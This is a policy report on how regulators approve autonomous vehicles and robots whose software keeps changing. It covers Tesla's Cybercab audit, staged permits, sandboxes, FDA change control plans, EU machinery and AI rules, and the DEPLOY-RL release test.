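Tesla's Cybercab shows how little the American federal system requires in advance. Tesla told NHTSA it had certified that the car meets every applicable federal safety standard. The regulator opened an audit of that certification on 3 September 2026, the day the car entered commercial service. Tesla launched with dozens of Cybercabs, according to the Associated Press report in NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026), while the audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

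The dispute is over which federal standards are "applicable" to the car. Some concern equipment that it lacks, such as fixed pedals and mirrors. NHTSA is examining how far Tesla relied on its conclusion that certain standards do not apply. That conclusion could be reasonable for some of them, since the agency rewrote several crash protection standards in 2022 to allow for vehicles without manual controls.

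A maker whose vehicle does not comply can apply for an exemption, but it must justify the departure from the standard and can sell no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. Tesla avoided both the application and the cap by certifying that the Cybercab complies. It told NHTSA that it would expand the service gradually, so it is also using stages, but it chooses the pace.

Even if the audit finds that Tesla was right about every standard, it will not show whether the Cybercab drives safely. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House proposal from early 2026, is meant to address this gap by requiring companies to have a safety case. It would also raise the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles a year, a large increase to allow without any condition tied to crash rates. The bill will lapse if it has not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

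### Sandboxes for other robots

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised exemption that lets a product operate within limits while officials work out permanent rules. It suits robots that fit no existing category, such as humanoids that perform in shopping centres.

An economic development area in Beijing has begun testing a permit scheme for commercial robot shows. According to 胡, a safety officer attends each performance, and an electronic fence at a fixed venue keeps the robot within its performance area. The fence would help if a robot wandered off the stage, but it would not have kept out the child who climbed over the cordon in Linyi, so the scheme also needs a solid barrier. A more complete version would require organisers to report every contact with a spectator, and would allow kicks and other forceful movements only after many shows without any such contact.

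Japan has used special zones for much longer. Fukuoka received approval in 2003 to test robots, including walking ones, on public roads, and Tsukuba began trials of small personal vehicles on its pavements in 2011. Since April 2023, a national law has allowed remotely supervised delivery robots on pavements at up to 6 km/h, provided the operator first notifies the local authorities. A sandbox should lead from local exemptions to a general rule in this way, but it took Japan about 20 years, and companies also spent much of that time making the robots work.

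### Whether staged permits reduce harm or cause delay

No study seems to compare injuries under staged permits with injuries under looser rules. Waymo's record cannot show whether staged permits reduce injuries, because the company follows similar internal stages in Arizona, which has no system like California's, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in both states. The best evidence for permits is that California has used them to stop dangerous operations quickly, as it did with Waymo on freeways and with Cruise in 2023. This probably prevented some injuries, but nobody knows how many.

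There is also little evidence that the permits cause delay. According to figures from the California Assembly, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver, down from a high of 58, and only six had received permits to test without one. Strict rules may have discouraged some companies, but others ran out of money or could not make their cars work. The mileage requirement alone should cause little delay, since ten cars each driving 150 miles a day would complete a 50,000-mile stage in about five weeks. The time officials take to review applications probably matters more.

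The clearest case of delay is California's ban on testing autonomous lorries over 10,000 pounds, which lasted until April 2026, a year after Aurora had begun driverless freight runs in Texas. Aurora and another company, Kodiak, received the first California testing permits in August (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Days earlier, the Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, had sued to have the new rules repealed. If the union wins, California could lose the staged system for lorries and return to a ban that produces no evidence about them.

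## Approving robots whose software keeps changing

A certificate normally describes one version of a product, but a robot company may replace its software every few weeks. If a regulator examines every release from scratch, robots keep running old software while fixes wait for approval. Robots in public will soon be running software that nobody outside the company has checked if the regulator examines only the first release. The most promising compromise is to approve a limited set of changes in advance, with tests each new version must pass, and to put fixed limits around whatever the model learns. The medical software industry has the most experience with such plans, though few of its companies use them.

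### An update that helps most people and harms cyclists

Suppose engineers retrain a driverless car's model, with this effect on injury crashes per 100 million miles:

| Who is hurt | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in vehicles | 50 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 10 | 8 |
| Cyclists | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 65 | 48 |

The update reduces injury crashes by 26% but doubles the number of cyclists hurt. It still passes any test that measures only total injury crashes. The engineers may not be able to keep the improvement and remove the harm, because both come from the same trained model.

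Crash reports would probably not reveal the problem in time. If the fleet drove 10 million miles before the next release, the new version would injure one cyclist on average, and there would be a 37% chance that it injured none.

Staged tests can find the problem sooner. If the old version fails in 2% of simulated encounters with cyclists, testing each version in about 900 encounters would detect a doubling to 4% roughly four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If engineers test ten such groups separately, a harmless update would fail at least one test about 40% of the time, so they need a rule for retesting on new scenarios.

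### Approving every version, or approving the process

Full re-approval means reviewing each software version as a new product. It suits large changes, such as a higher top speed, but delays fixes. A two-month review of Waymo's first school bus fix would have left its cars driving near school buses with a known fault for another two months, unless the company had kept them away.

Alternatively, an authority can approve the way a company trains, tests and releases its software, and then let it release new versions by itself. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, does part of this for cars in countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its system of managing software updates. It must record which approved features each update affects, and return to the authority if the update could affect the vehicle's approval. If an installation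 fails, the car must restore the previous version or enter a safe state. These rules help an investigator establish which software a car was running, but they do not set a driving test for the new version.

A company with a good process can still release a bad update, as Waymo did in August 2025. Approving a company's process therefore works best when the authority sees the results of each release and can withdraw the company's freedom to update.

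### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. Under a 2022 law, it can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The maker can then change the device exactly as the plan describes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a presentation for manufacturers, divides a plan into three parts. The last column of this table gives an invented equivalent for a delivery robot.

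| Part | What it contains | What a delivery robot's plan could include |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | A few specific changes, whether software or people will make them, and whether every device gets them | Retrain the model that predicts where pedestrians will walk, using data from four approved districts |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test against pass marks set in advance, and release the update | Separate pass marks for wheelchair users, cyclists and children, with ten robots receiving the update first |
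| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | Whether more cautious predictions would make robots stop on kerb ramps |

The FDA illustrates this with a system that highlights possible cancers during imaging. Its plan allows faster detection if accuracy stays above a set level, so a retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new application. A version for a different dose of the imaging drug needs one because the plan did not include that change. According to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, a maker also loses the exemption if it departs from the planned tests or misses their targets, and changing the plan generally requires a new application.

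Plans can cover software that updates itself. The FDA's December 2024 guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), includes automatic "continuous learning" as well as updates that people review. A revised version replaced that guidance in August 2025.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under such a plan. The Fibresolve software helps doctors use CT scans to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the old model when the lung capacity measurement is missing.

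The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217. The old version identified 34 and correctly ruled out 188. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. It required the new version to meet the original accuracy targets and the data to rule out a loss of more than 10 percentage points against the old version.

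A robot's plan would need much stricter margins than that. If a robot stops for a dummy child in 99% of track runs, a nine-point drop would mean it hits the dummy ten times as often. Small losses can also accumulate when engineers compare each version only with the one before it, since five successive losses of four points add up to 20. Fibresolve's developers avoided this by comparing the update with the version the FDA originally authorised. A robot company should do the same, and add new test cases for each update so that its engineers do not gradually tune the model to the same tests.

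Here too, average results masked poor performance in some patients. Among patients with well-preserved lung capacity, both versions detected only 11.8% of those with the disease. The plan called for comparisons between subgroups, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe their subgroup results as exploratory, and some groups were so small that the comparisons could have missed a drop in performance in one of them.

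Most medical device makers do not use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168. The researchers who studied the 794 devices said they had not identified what was keeping makers from using the plans.

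A plan covers only changes that the maker can anticipate. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of a European proposal to adopt such plans for medical devices. This limit matters even more for permissionless iteration, because the fix for an unforeseen problem may fall outside the plan, and the company would then have to apply for approval when speed matters most. A plan should therefore always let a company slow its robots down or keep them off a street without asking first.

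### Limits that hold whatever the model learns

A regulator can also require limits that a fixed controller enforces, as in CogRun. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 4 mph, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking) ≈ 0.36 + 0.80 ≈ 1.2 metres

A controller that brakes whenever a sensor detects something within 1.2 metres ahead should prevent the robot from driving into a stationary person, whatever the learned model commands. An inspector can test this once and repeat the test only when the controller, brakes or sensor change. The controller would not stop the robot from obstructing people or tripping them, and the method is harder to apply to cars. For a car at 30 mph, even with much stronger brakes, the same calculation gives about 15 metres, and a car that stopped for everything within that distance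 ahead would keep stopping in ordinary city traffic.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, makes limits of this kind a legal requirement from 20 January 2027. It excludes motor vehicles but should cover most humanoids and pavement robots. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", it requires that:

- the machine does not act outside its defined task and movement space
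- people can correct it at any time to keep it safe
- the maker's risk assessment includes hazards it can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve
- the machine can record data about its safety-related decisions, which the maker keeps for a year

The regulation also forbids changes to a machine's settings during its learning phase if they could create a hazard. Limiting a humanoid's movement space would not by itself protect a child within reach of its leg, because the child is inside that space.

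An outside body must assess machine-learning systems that perform a safety function and have self-evolving behaviour. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists the regulation's assessment procedures, which include examining a design and approving the maker's whole quality system. The requirement covers only the safety system, so a maker that leaves safety to a fixed controller could avoid outside assessment. This gives makers a useful incentive to use fixed controllers, provided those controllers can prevent the harm.

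The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, notes that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after deployment, or also models that makers train and freeze before deployment. Under the narrower reading, a company that retrains its fleet every month could escape the special rules, because no robot changes its own model.

### When European law requires a new assessment

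The EU's AI Act has a rule that resembles the FDA's plans. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but changes that the provider defined during the first assessment do not count as one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed those definitions must be.

The rule will not apply directly to most robots in public. Cars and aircraft were already outside the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk products, and in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery too. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that until then, the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements apply, and makers may rely on technical standards written for the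 AI Act.

The Commission must carry over the Act's provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, but it is not required to carry over Article 43, which contains the rule on new assessments. The Machinery Regulation's own definition of substantial modification covers only changes "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer" that create or increase a risk and require extra protective measures. A company that planned monthly retraining could argue that no release meets this definition. The Commission could close this gap by requiring a specific plan with tests, as the FDA does.

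The Commission must carry over the Act's provision on systems that continue to learn, among others. This provision requires developers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's outputs distort the data it later learns from. For example, a delivery robot that learns to avoid busy kerb ramps would record few encounters with wheelchair users there, so its next version would have little data on such encounters to learn from.

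European aviation guidance is more cautious about learning after approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's March 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train and then freeze before approval, and leaves models that keep learning in operation for later work. Developers can retrain a model on the ground, but the new version counts as a design change. The agency approves major changes, while approved design organisations can approve minor ones. For robots, this approach would rule out online learning but allow fleet learning with reviewed releases.

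| Rules | What they cover | What they require for a new version | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act | High-risk products still under its main rules, such as many medical devices | New assessment after a substantial change, unless defined in advance | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Most humanoids and pavement robots | Continued compliance with safety limits, and further approval if a change affects a certified safety design | From 20 January 2027, with AI additions by August 2028 |
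| UN Regulation 156 | Cars in countries that apply it | Records of the update, and a return to the authority if it could affect the approval | In force since January 2021 |
| Aviation guidance | Aircraft systems with frozen models | Approval as a design change | Issued March 2024 |

The AI Act date comes from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### A release test that can abstain

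Plans and process approvals both need a rule for deciding whether a new version passes. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose one for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. It can approve a controller, reject it or abstain, in which case a conventional controller does the job. Robo-COP tries a retrained model on real tasks, whereas DEPLOY-RL decides from simulation:

1. The operator writes a "deployment contract". It specifies how often each operating condition occurs, the highest acceptable failure rate (5% in the experiments) and the conventional controller to use as a fallback.
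2. A search tests the new controller in simulation, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure.
3. A second model, the certifier, turns those results into a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. The researchers compare the certifier's scores for 500 other controllers with how those controllers performed under the contract. This gives a safety margin to add to each new score.
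5. The system deploys the controller if its score plus the margin is at most 0.05, rejects it if the score alone is above 0.05, and otherwise abstains.

With a margin of 0.02, for example, it would deploy a controller that scored 0.02, abstain at 0.04 and reject at 0.07.

Jang and colleagues tested this method on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. It reached a definite decision in 88.6% of cases, and 4.4% of the controllers it deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival method. Without the option to abstain, the unsafe share rose to 16.4%.

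The formal guarantee is weaker than those results. It ensures only that a submitted controller has at most a 10% chance of being both unsafe and deployed. If the system deployed 20 of every 100 submitted controllers, 10 of those 20 could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. A controller counts as unsafe only if it fails in more than 5% of conditions, so a delivery robot with 30 encounters per trip could fail in one or two of them on every trip and still count as safe. A city could set a far lower limit, but by the zero-failure rule, showing that a robot fails in fewer than one encounter in a million would take about 3 million simulated encounters without a failure.

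The guarantee also depends on assumptions that public spaces strain:

| Assumption | Difficulty on a street |
| --- | --- |
| The new controller comes from the same population as the 500 used for comparison | Each version learns from data that earlier ones collected, and the company submits its favourite |
| The comparison uses fresh conditions, separate from those in the search | Companies like to reuse difficult scenes |
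| Real conditions match the contract | Roadworks, weather and crowds change, and pedestrians adapt to the robot |
| The simulator matches reality | Simulated people may not react as real people do |

The worst problem is probably conditions that don't match the contract. When they differed from it by 10%, the unsafe share rose from 4.4% to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced that 19.4% to 9.2%, but it requires noticing the change and collecting new data. The search also handles only about five to ten kinds of variation, such as sensor noise and delay, and a busy pavement has many more.

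Falling back is also easier in a factory, where a conventional controller can keep the plant running. A delivery robot may have no conventional controller that can handle a crowded pavement, so abstaining would usually mean keeping its previous software. That is sensible unless the update was meant to fix a dangerous fault. In that case, the company should also keep its robots away from situations where the fault appears.
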